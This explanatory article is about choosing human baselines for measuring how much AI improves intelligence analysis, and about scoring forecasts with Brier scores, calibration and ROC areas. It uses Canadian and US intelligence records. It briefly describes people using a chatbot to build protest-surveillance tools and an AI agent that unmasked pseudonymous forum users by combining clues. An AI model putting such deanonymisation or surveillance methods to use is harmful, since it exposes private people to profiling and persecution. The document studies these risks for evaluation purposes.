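# Measuring how much AI improves intelligence-style analysis: choosing the human baseline

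## Uplift, baselines and the work of intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments that other people can act on. Government analysts do it for ministers and generals, and police forces, companies and investigative journalists do similar work. Language models can now do parts of this work, or help a person do it. Researchers measure how much the models help as *uplift*, the change in human performance on a task caused by access to an AI system, compared with the same or similar people without access. Measuring uplift requires a human baseline, and for intelligence analysis it is far from obvious whose performance that should be.

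### From collection to judgment

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals agency GCHQ, describes the British intelligence process in four stages. Government sets a requirement for information (tasking), and the agencies gather material (collection). "All-source" analysts, who use every kind of material and not just intercepts or satellite pictures, then work out what it means (analysis and assessment). The finished product goes to decision-makers (dissemination). In practice, the stages run at the same time and feed back into each other.

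The analysis stage involves two different jobs. Analysts combine information from scattered sources, and they reach conclusions that those sources don't fully settle. Suppose, for example, that a bomb damages a railway bridge and an analyst must use 50 news reports to work out who planted it.

In an *aggregation task*, the available reports already contain the answer, and the analyst has to find the relevant facts and combine them into one correct picture. For example, report 7 describes a white van near a bridge. Report 23, in another language, mentions a rental firm that is missing a white van. Report 41 names the customer, and report 12, on an unrelated subject, lists that customer as a member of a small militant group. An analyst can fail through ordinary mistakes such as skipping report 12, reading two spellings of one name as two people, or counting six copies of the same agency story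 as six confirmations.

Now take report 41 away. What is left is a claim of responsibility from group A, which has claimed other groups' attacks before, and a device that resembles the ones group B builds. Both groups had a motive. Perfect reading won't produce a name any more. The analyst has to say something like "70% likely to be group B", and that is an *inference task*: judging how likely a hypothesis or future event is, given incomplete evidence. (Scoring a probability also takes different machinery from checking a name against an answer key.)

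Real assignments mix the two, which makes each hard to measure. If people with AI give better probabilities about the bridge, they may have reasoned better, or they may just have read all 50 reports when the others stopped at 30. The distinction also matters to the customers of intelligence. In interviews and exercises with British officials in 2023–24, Hughes and colleagues found that decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. This is evidence of their trust in AI, not of its accuracy, and the models have changed a great deal since.

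### What counts as uplift

The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit a group of people, give a random half of them access to an AI system, set everyone the same task and compare the average scores:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{average score with AI} - \text{average score without AI}$$

The people who work without the system under test are the *control arm*. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should be similar in talent and effort, apart from sampling error, and the researchers can attribute the remaining difference in results to the AI.

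The formula can give a zero or negative result. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, warned that language models were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners with experience of such trials, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because the effect may not be positive, but still uses the term.

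A *human baseline* is whatever level of human performance an evaluator compares with an AI-assisted or AI-only result. It can come from a control arm, but also from a panel of experts who took the same test last year or a published record of analysts' accuracy. Paskov and colleagues distinguish control conditions, which identify the causal effect within a study, from baselines, which are reference points for comparing effects between studies or over time.

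"Baseline" is also used more loosely to mean the participants' own scores before they got the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework paper with 33 guidelines for running such trials, warns that an earlier measurement is no substitute for a randomised control group. If an analyst does better on the second set of reports than on the first, the cause might be the AI, but it might also be practice or an easier set.

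People mistake several other quantities for uplift, most often the AI's performance on its own. A model may read the 50 reports and name the right group, but a person using it may still ask the wrong question, distrust a correct answer or accept a bad one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore lists automated tests separately from human uplift studies, which it defines relative to a "status quo" such as internet search. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that cooperate on AI testing.

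It is easy to confuse what a model can do with how much it helps a person. In 2023 the AI Safety Institute worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, to score language models on the separate steps of a cyberattack, and concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which the models could make a novice more capable or faster. The institute acknowledged that the findings rested on experts' judgment and that it had not measured how people performed without a model. Its conclusion about novices was therefore an extrapolation from what the models could do.

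Speed is a harder case. The same institute found that web search and language models often gave users broadly the same level of information, though the models were sometimes quicker. That is a gain in time but not in quality, although saving time can improve quality when there is a deadline. If an analyst has one hour for the 50 reports, a tool that only speeds up her reading will raise her score, because she reaches report 41. With a week to read them, she may score just as well without the tool. A figure for uplift in accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers also report the time limit.

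Finally, improvement between model versions is different from uplift. If a new model scores 80 on a test where its predecessor scored 70, the ten points measure the difference between the two models. To measure uplift, researchers would need to have people do the task with each model, and the result would still be uplift over the older model, not over working without AI.

### One word, several meanings

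According to *Principles and Guidelines*, which draws on documents from 2024 and 2025, leading organisations have used "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research organisation RAND used it most broadly, in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), to mean any increase in human performance from access to AI. The AI Safety Institute tied the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic also concentrated on dangerous uses, specifically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not define how to measure the effect. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant changes in performance from one model version to the next.

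OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, includes an unusually specific human baseline without calling it one. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

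Others use "uplift" to describe a benefit. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American policy organisation SCSP, predicted a "considerable uplift to strategic warning", meaning that governments would have more time to prevent a crisis or prepare for it.

A reader who sees only the phrase "significant uplift" can't tell whether a person or a model improved, or what the improvement is relative to. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" and offers a template for a well-scoped claim. The template is hard to fill in without naming the comparison. In the bridge example, the claim would state how much access to a chatbot changed the number of facts that second-year politics students linked correctly in a two-hour session, compared with similar students using a search engine, and give the margin of error.

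### Who gains from cheaper analysis

Much of the interest in measuring this skill comes from worry about misuse. Monitoring a population, profiling a person or choosing a target used to take trained staff. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, relay an earlier warning that machine-learning tools are taking over monitoring work that once needed extensive human labour, and that language models could help to identify political dissent at scale. They also describe how, in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities, and had it analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. Much of this was programming help, so the case is better evidence of demand for automated surveillance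 than of how much AI improves analysis.

*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that a state might build, "CIA analysts in a data-center", in which models would fuse satellite images, phone-location traces, social media records and documents into a single system that an official could question. The paper also reports a preliminary uplift study of document analysis.

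A single person with a grudge is at the other end of the scale. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. The task is nearly pure aggregation, such as combining an employer mentioned in one comment with a home town mentioned in another. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their real names are easier to find than people who hide them, so the 67% probably overstates how well the method works.

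Their explanation of the threat matters more for choosing a baseline. The agent relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, and it cut the cost of the work without necessarily exceeding human ability. A comparison with a good investigator on one case, with no time limit, could therefore show no gain. The danger would still be real, since hardly anyone would pay an investigator to unmask 338 strangers. The gain also depends on what the misuser can already do. A security service with thousands of staff would mostly be able to handle more cases, whereas a stalker or a small armed group would gain analytical skills it had lacked.

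Legitimate analysts want the same capability. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI can find patterns in volumes of data that no human could read, and that refusing to use it risks breaching the British profession's standard of comprehensive coverage. They cite an American estimate that AI support with tasks such as transcription and research could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year. A ministry and a stalker would use the same skill, but measuring how much AI helps each requires a different comparison. The ministry needs to know whether its trained staff do better with AI than they did with their existing tools, while someone assessing misuse needs to know what an untrained person can do now that they couldn't do before.

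### The same score beside different people

Imagine, then, that a student with an AI system spends two hours on the 50 reports about the bridge. The answer key contains 20 facts that matter, and the student finds and correctly connects 16 of them. Is that a large gain? Here are some invented scores for people without the AI:

| Comparison, without AI | Facts found | Gap to the AI-assisted student |
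|---|---|---|
| A similar student | 7 | 9 |
| A senior analyst | 14 | 2 |
| A team of four analysts | 16 | 0 |

The AI-assisted result is the same in every row. Strictly, only the nine-point difference is uplift, because it is the only one due entirely to the AI. The gaps to the senior analyst and to the team also reflect differences in training and headcount, but they are still worth knowing. A gap of zero to the team would mean that one student with AI can now do the work of a small unit, and reporting this as "no uplift" would reverse its meaning.

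The uplift also depends on who uses the AI. If the senior analyst used the same system and went from 14 to 17, the uplift would be three points. There is some evidence of a similar pattern, though it comes from hacking rather than analysis. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a trial with 157 people for the AI Security Institute. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant, so this ordering is at best suggestive. Novices also differ in how much they gain. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* describes an experiment with 732 people in which AI most helped those who had low skill but whose confidence matched their ability.

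The table also leaves out which tools the unaided people had. The student who found seven facts might have had a search engine and machine translation, or no software at all. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that limited control groups to basic internet search or non-AI tools, and of others that gave them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the measured effect is always relative to some earlier technology. Giving the control student last year's chatbot would be realistic today and would shrink the nine-point difference, perhaps to very little.

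The exercise takes away the classified reporting, the colleagues to argue with and the years of files on both militant groups that the senior analyst has at work. Working alone from 50 news articles with a two-hour limit is a different and poorer job, so her score of 14 may be a weak measure of how good she is at her real job.

Better reporting would help readers see such choices. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) make that case for AI testing generally in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number, expertise and resources of the people in a human baseline. But researchers still have to decide which people to compare against, and with what tools, time and information. The right choice may well differ between the two tasks.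 For aggregation, a researcher can write an answer key and test a fresh control arm in an afternoon. For inference about real events, the correct answer may not be known for months, so researchers may be tempted to skip the control arm and use a published record of analysts' accuracy instead.

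## How an analytic judgment is scored

Suppose an analyst says there is a 70% chance that group B bombed a bridge, and it turns out that group A did it. That doesn't prove her wrong, because she allowed a 30% chance that it wasn't group B. One case also can't show whether 70% was the right probability. To score probabilities, researchers need many of them, the correct answer for each, and a rule for measuring how far each probability was from the answer.

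### The Brier score

The usual rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

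The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of an event is $p$ but states $f$. Her expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

An analyst's expected squared error is the squared difference between the probability she states and the one she believes, plus a term that depends only on her belief. She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. If the score used absolute error instead, she would do better to exaggerate. If she believes an event is 70% likely, her expected absolute error is 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

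Published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version of the formula. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores for a two-answer question range from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

### Ten forecasts, worked through

Suppose the analyst makes ten forecasts about the two militant groups, each on whether a particular attack, arrest or split will happen within three months. She uses only three different probabilities.

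| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Squared errors, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.76 |

The errors total 1.32, so her Brier score is 0.132. That number mixes how good she is with how hard the questions were. To separate the two, Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, a study of Canadian government forecasts, split the score into three parts:

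$$B = VI - DI + CI$$

$VI$ is the variance of the outcomes. Four of the ten events happened, so the base rate $\bar{o}$ is 0.4 and

$$VI = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

This is also the score of someone who knew the base rate and nothing else, and said 40% every time.

$DI$ is discrimination, or how well she separated the events that happened from those that didn't. For each row $k$ of the table, it compares the observed frequency $\bar{o}_k$ with the base rate, weighted by the number of forecasts $N_k$:

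$$DI = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 = \frac{4(0-0.4)^2 + 2(0.5-0.4)^2 + 4(0.75-0.4)^2}{10} = 0.115$$

$CI$ is calibration, the gap between the probability $f_k$ that she stated and the frequency that followed. Zero is perfect:

$$CI = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 = \frac{4(0.1-0)^2 + 2(0.4-0.5)^2 + 4(0.8-0.75)^2}{10} = 0.007$$

Combining the terms gives $0.24 - 0.115 + 0.007 = 0.132$, as before. She is well calibrated, but her discrimination is what makes her useful. Someone who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help a minister decide which attack to prepare for.

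With so few forecasts, a single outcome can change the parts a lot. If the one event in the 40% row had not happened, that row's observed frequency would have been zero instead of 50%. Merkle and Hartman warn that the method gives biased estimates of the values a large sample would yield, and that researchers often have to round forecasts into groups before they can use it. A trial in which each person answers ten questions can compare average Brier scores between arms, but ten answers are too few to measure any one person's calibration well.

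$DI$ also does not depend on direction. If the analyst had said 80% wherever she said 10%, and vice versa, her $DI$ would still be 0.115.

### Ranking and skill

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve does reflect direction. To draw the curve, a researcher treats every forecast above a cut-off as a "yes", plots the share of real events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged, and repeats this for every cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

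The ten forecasts contain 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The analyst ranked 19 correctly, tied 4 and got 1 backwards, so her area is 21/24, or 0.875. The area depends only on the order of the forecasts. If she halved every probability, it would stay at 0.875 while her Brier score rose from 0.132 to 0.193. Someone deciding whether to close a railway needs an accurate probability, and the area doesn't measure that accuracy.

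The skill score compares her with the person who knows only the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{VI} = 1 - \frac{0.132}{0.24} = 0.45$$

A forecaster with a skill score of 0.45 has removed 45% of the error she would have made by always forecasting the base rate. This score can mislead as a way to compare people who answered different questions, because a pooled base rate can hide differences between the questions. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) showed this problem in weather forecasting, where scorers pool places with different climates. Suppose half the questions concern events that happen 90% of the time, and the other half events that happen 10% of the time. Someone who forecasts those two rates has an error of 0.09. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% gives an error of 0.25, so this person earns a skill score of 0.64 without any insight into individual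 cases.

Some scores also depend on how the statements are worded. If each of the analyst's four 10% forecasts of "will attack" is reworded as a 90% forecast of "will not attack", her beliefs and her Brier score stay the same. But eight of the ten statements now come true, so $VI$ falls to 0.16 and her skill score drops from 0.45 to 0.175. Her ROC area also falls, to 0.81. Merkle and Hartman point out that when questions cover many subjects, the choice of which answer counts as the first is arbitrary, yet the parts of the score depend on it.

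Scores also depend on which forecasts authors choose to publish. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) scored the forecasts in 14 published documents on international politics. Their average absolute error was 0.356, not much better than the 0.5 from always saying 50%. Yet the probabilities were on average only 11 percentage points from the observed frequencies. The paper attributes this to authors leaving out obvious forecasts and preferring to write about things that will probably happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts near 75% would show almost no discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't.

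For these reasons, it is risky to compare a skill score or an ROC area from a published record with one from a new trial. Within a trial the problem mostly disappears, because both arms answer the same questions and researchers can subtract one arm's average Brier score from the other's.

### Turning words into numbers

Most analysts express probabilities in words rather than percentages. In March 1951, a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, had meant about 65%, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the estimate's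 squared error is 0.04 if the scorer reads the phrase as 20% and 0.64 if they read it as 80%.

Kent's remedy was a table that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Kent abandoned a first draft with 11 levels because the evidence didn't seem to justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought even five levels gave language a bogus precision.

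The official American and British scales now have seven steps. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the British scale is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
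| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% and over |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but "a realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so a scorer has no official term for 50% or 78%. British guidance is to prefer words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might look too precise.

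Both governments distinguish probability from *confidence*, which describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A scorer who reads "high confidence" as "90% likely" therefore changes the meaning, although many analysts confuse the two themselves.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, measures how much accuracy is lost when phrases replace numerical probabilities. It uses 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world affairs, made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a phrase would cover, then recalculated the Brier scores. With only two ranges, roughly what "we assess that" conveys, scores worsened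 by 31% on average. With three ranges, matching low, moderate and high confidence, they worsened by 12%. With the seven official American ranges, they worsened by 0.7%.

For most people, then, the official scale loses little accuracy if analysts use it properly, but the best forecasters lose more. Among "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year, using the seven American ranges raised error by 6% on average, and using two ranges raised it by 562%, though their errors were so small to begin with that even a modest increase is a large percentage. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, as many as Kent had tried and abandoned.

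Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already given, and didn't test how the same people would have answered in words. Even so, both arms of an uplift trial should answer in percentages, because if the control arm writes "likely" while the AI-assisted arm writes "72%", some of the difference in scores will come from the format. For example, rounding the ten forecasts above to 25% or 75% raises the Brier score from 0.132 to 0.163, with no change in the analyst's thinking.

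That advice doesn't help with reports that already exist. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many analysts were convinced that scoring such reports was impossible or inappropriate. The analysts said that forecasts were too vague and that the truth often remained unknown. Some thought accuracy was the wrong standard because the purpose of analysis was to give policymakers understanding and options.

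To address the complaint about vagueness, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman had several people read a report and write down the probability that its text conveyed, regardless of what they themselves believed. One American estimate stated that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers took this to mean an 80%, 85%, 75%, 85% and 70% chance that outside actors would *not* be a major driver, and the researchers averaged these figures. If the readers had disagreed widely, that would have been evidence that the sentence meant very little. Separate experts, who hadn't seen the forecasts, then judged what had happened.

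Across ten documents and 144 events, the probabilities readers inferred matched how often the events happened fairly well. Of the 34 events readers judged around 80% likely, 28 happened. Of the 15 they judged around 60% likely, 7 did. Lehner and colleagues had suspected that analysts overestimated their own accuracy, but reported that their data didn't support this. However, the method measures what readers take from a report, which may differ from what its author believed, as Kent found.

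### What counts as the right answer

All these scores need *ground truth*, the answer against which a judgment is scored. Researchers can get it in four ways, each of which can fail.

**An observed outcome** is the most convincing standard, because nobody designing the test had to decide the answer. But suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance of a second bridge attack, the police post guards, and the guards deter the bombers. She scores 0.64, the same as if there had been no threat. Analysts call this the paradox of warning, and some cite it as a reason not to score forecasts. Lehner and colleagues replied that it is a hypothesis to test. Independent judges could sort forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have and those that didn't, and researchers could compare accuracy across the groups.

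Outcomes can also be hard to determine. In the Iraq example, one expert judged the statement about outside actors definitely false, and another couldn't answer. In the 2012 study, pairs of raters who both reached a verdict agreed only 79% of the time. Mandel and Barnes couldn't determine the outcomes of about a fifth of the forecasts that had numbers, usually because the event was too loosely defined. They left these forecasts out of their main analysis, then tested whether this mattered by coding the outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

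**A computed answer** avoids the wait. Researchers invent a case, state the probabilities that matter, and apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Say that group B starts with a 40% chance of being responsible and group A with 60%. Group B uses this kind of device in 80% of its attacks, and group A in 20%. Once investigators identify the device, the chance that it was group B is

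$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 73\%$$

A second, independent clue that points to B just as strongly raises the answer to 91%. A careful participant may suspect that both clues come from the same police briefing, treat them as one, and stay at 73%. If the answer key assumes independence, she loses marks for a sensible doubt. Lehner and colleagues used this kind of calculation to check their own raters. In their worked example, each rater is right 79% of the time, so two who agree are right 93% of the time. The 93% would be too high if both had believed the same mistaken news story.

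**Planted facts** work well for scoring aggregation. Researchers write the 50 reports about the bridge themselves and hide 20 facts in them, so they know what there is to find. But they can also create connections they didn't intend. Two invented characters might share a surname and a home town by accident, and a participant who reports them as possible relatives has read the documents correctly. This still counts as an error under the answer key unless someone reviews unexpected answers before scoring.

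**Expert consensus** is the remaining standard when there is no outcome to observe and no answer to compute. In a German trial of AI assistance, for example, researchers scored participants against experts' answers. But experts can agree and still be wrong. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate assessed that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents, but searchers did not find the weapons after the 2003 invasion. If an exercise in late 2002 had used that assessment as its answer key, a participant who gave a 20% chance that Iraq was making chemical weapons would have scored 0.64, and one who gave 90% would have scored 0.01 (lower is better). Against the truth, their scores would have been 0.04 and 0.81.

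In an uplift trial, this error could favour the AI. A language model trained on the experts' published views will tend to steer users towards the answer key, and the trial would count their agreement with it as improvement. Recruiting more experts won't help if they all rely on the same sources.

### Counting found facts

Aggregation tasks with an answer key don't need probabilities. Researchers count correct findings, false findings and misses, and calculate two shares:

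$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct findings}}{\text{all findings reported}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct findings}}{\text{all facts in the key}}$$

The student with AI found 16 of the 20 facts about the bridge, a recall of 80%. If she also reported 4 links that don't exist, 16 of the 20 links she reported are real, so her precision is also 80%. Another student might list 40 links and get 18 right. His recall is 90%, but his precision is 45%, and someone will have to check 22 false leads, some of them about innocent people. If a trial reported only recall, he would rank first. AI makes this a practical worry because a model can produce long lists of plausible links in very little time.

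Neither share reflects how much each fact matters. A student who misses only report 12, which ties the van's customer to the militant group, has a recall of 95% and still can't say who planted the bomb. Researchers can give the crucial facts more weight or score the final answer separately, as long as they choose the method before they see the results.

### Grading the report instead

Agencies more often grade the written report. The American standards list nine criteria, including describing sources properly, separating evidence from assumption, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. Accuracy is also one of the nine, but analysts are required only to make the most accurate judgment possible from the information available. Under Britain's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should likewise mark which judgments rest only on assumptions. Outsiders can't easily check how the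 American grading works, because the document describing the scale didn't appear to be public, according to van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019).

A high grade shows that a report is well made, but a well-made report can still be wrong. It can cite every source, weigh three explanations, state its doubts in the approved words and name the wrong group, and a badly argued report can name the right one by luck. Reviewers also cannot easily tell which ways of working lead to accurate answers. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman point to professions that constantly review their own cases and still learn false lessons. Experienced interrogators, for example, are confident that they can spot a liar but do no better than untrained students. Faulty memory adds to the problem. In research cited by Lehner et al., political analysts remembered their earlier probabilities as 10 to 15 points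 closer to what had happened than they really were.

Language models write fluent, orderly prose, which is a further reason for caution in uplift trials. AI could raise grades for clarity and structure while leaving the judgments no better, or making them worse.

Even so, there is a strong case for grading when no outcome will ever appear. Only about 60% of the judgments in the Canadian reports were straightforward forecasts. A quarter explained past or current events, such as why a government had acted, and the rest were conditional on something that might never happen. Kent noted that some questions have no answer yet because the foreign leaders concerned haven't made up their minds. If researchers scored only what they could check, they would ignore much of the job, and analysts would have a reason to avoid hard questions. Lehner and colleagues insisted on measurement, but they also thought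 critical review was the right way to examine a single failed forecast, because calibration describes a collection of judgments and reveals little about any one of them.

Graders can score reports without knowing which analysts had access to the AI. Researchers can also check the grades against outcomes on questions that do resolve. If reports with high grades are no more accurate on those questions than reports with lower grades, the grades are poor evidence of accuracy on questions that never resolve.

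## How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't systematically check how their forecasts turned out, so they don't know how accurate they are or which way they tend to err. The best-documented exception is Canadian and began with one person, Barnes. Mandel recalled in Policy Options that Barnes was already tracking forecast outcomes when the two met, and that Mandel offered to do the statistics.

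### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit, between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the unit's reports listed a probability beside each forecast, chosen from nine values ranging from 0/10 to 10/10. Readers of the finished reports did not see these numbers. One forecast, for example, gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

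The analysts sorted their own judgments into forecasts, conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely") and explanations, and a manager had the final say. If a judgment appeared twice in a report, only the first appearance counted. Most of the judgments dropped out before scoring:

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| With a numeric probability | 1,943 |
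| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| By one analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division decided what had happened. Each coded a separate batch of forecasts, and both coded another 50, agreeing on 90% of them.

The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of even odds, if a forecast of exactly 50% counts as a "no". The area under the ROC curve was 0.940. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into outcome variance, discrimination and calibration:

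$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

Forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored 0.240, so the skill score is 0.69. The invented analyst in the previous section faced questions with the same variance and scored 0.132. The Canadians made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they didn't get their good score by staying close to 50%.

Senior analysts, who usually had more than four years in the unit, separated events from non-events better than junior analysts, with ROC areas of 0.951 and 0.909. They made up less than half the team but produced 68% of the forecasts. Questions were not assigned at random, so some of the accuracy gap may come from differences in the work each group got. The ROC area was 0.966 for forecasts that experts rated easier and 0.913 for harder ones. It didn't differ detectably by the importance of the forecast or by whether the outcome was due within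 six months.

These scores reflect the work of an organisation more than that of individual analysts. An analyst wrote the first draft of a forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues and other officials often commented. Someone working alone for two hours in an uplift trial has none of that help.

### Too cautious

The analysts' main calibration error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their confidence was too low by a median of 10.6 percentage points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones. The gap was also larger for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, so Mandel and Barnes suspected that the opposite pattern came from a professional norm of caution among analysts who must defend their judgments to managers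 and sceptical officials.

A consistent error can be corrected afterwards. Mandel and Barnes pushed every probability $f$ away from 50% with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the push. Calibration was best at $a = 2.2$, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The formula never changes the order of the forecasts, so discrimination stays the same and the Brier score falls to about 0.060. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another of the unit's nine values, cut the gap to 4.6 points.

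Mandel and Barnes chose the value of $a$ using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new forecasts. They advised other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts, since it would make an overconfident agency's forecasts worse. The simpler version, which turns 90% into 100%, improves the average score, but a minister who hears that something is certain may stop preparing for the alternative.

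### The forecasts that dropped out

The main scores leave out the roughly 20% of numeric forecasts that had no clear outcome. They also leave out about 16% of all unconditional forecasts, which had no number because they relied on words such as "could" or "might". If analysts write vaguely when they are unsure, leaving these cases out makes the record look better than it is.

Mandel and Barnes tested the effect of both exclusions. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090 when they coded the unclear outcomes between 0.25 and 0.75, and to 0.097 when they instead treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%.

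The first test is lenient, because a forecast scored against an outcome of 0.5 can't be penalized by more than 0.25, however wrong it was. But the result also holds under a harsher assumption. If all 753 forecasts in the two groups did no better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, the average over all 2,315 forecasts would be about 0.13, still far better than 0.24. Missing cases could make the forecasts look somewhat better than they were, but they can't account for most of the apparent skill.

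### Were the questions easy?

A more serious objection is that the analysts may have been answering easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published alongside the Canadian study, pointed out that more than half the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01. A forecast gets one of those scores if it gives a probability of 0% or 10% to an event that doesn't happen, or 90% or 100% to one that does. The forecasts also had short horizons, with 59% due within six months and 96% within a year.

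The outcome variance of 0.240 is close to the maximum of 0.25, but this is only weak evidence that always predicting no change would have failed. Variance depends on how analysts word their forecasts, and they could word the absence of change as an event. In one Canadian forecast, distrust was almost certain to stop a relationship of convenience from becoming a stronger alliance. If the two sides carry on as before, that counts as an occurrence. An analyst who mixes such statements with forecasts that wars won't start can produce a near-even split of outcomes, even if "nothing will change" is the right answer every time.

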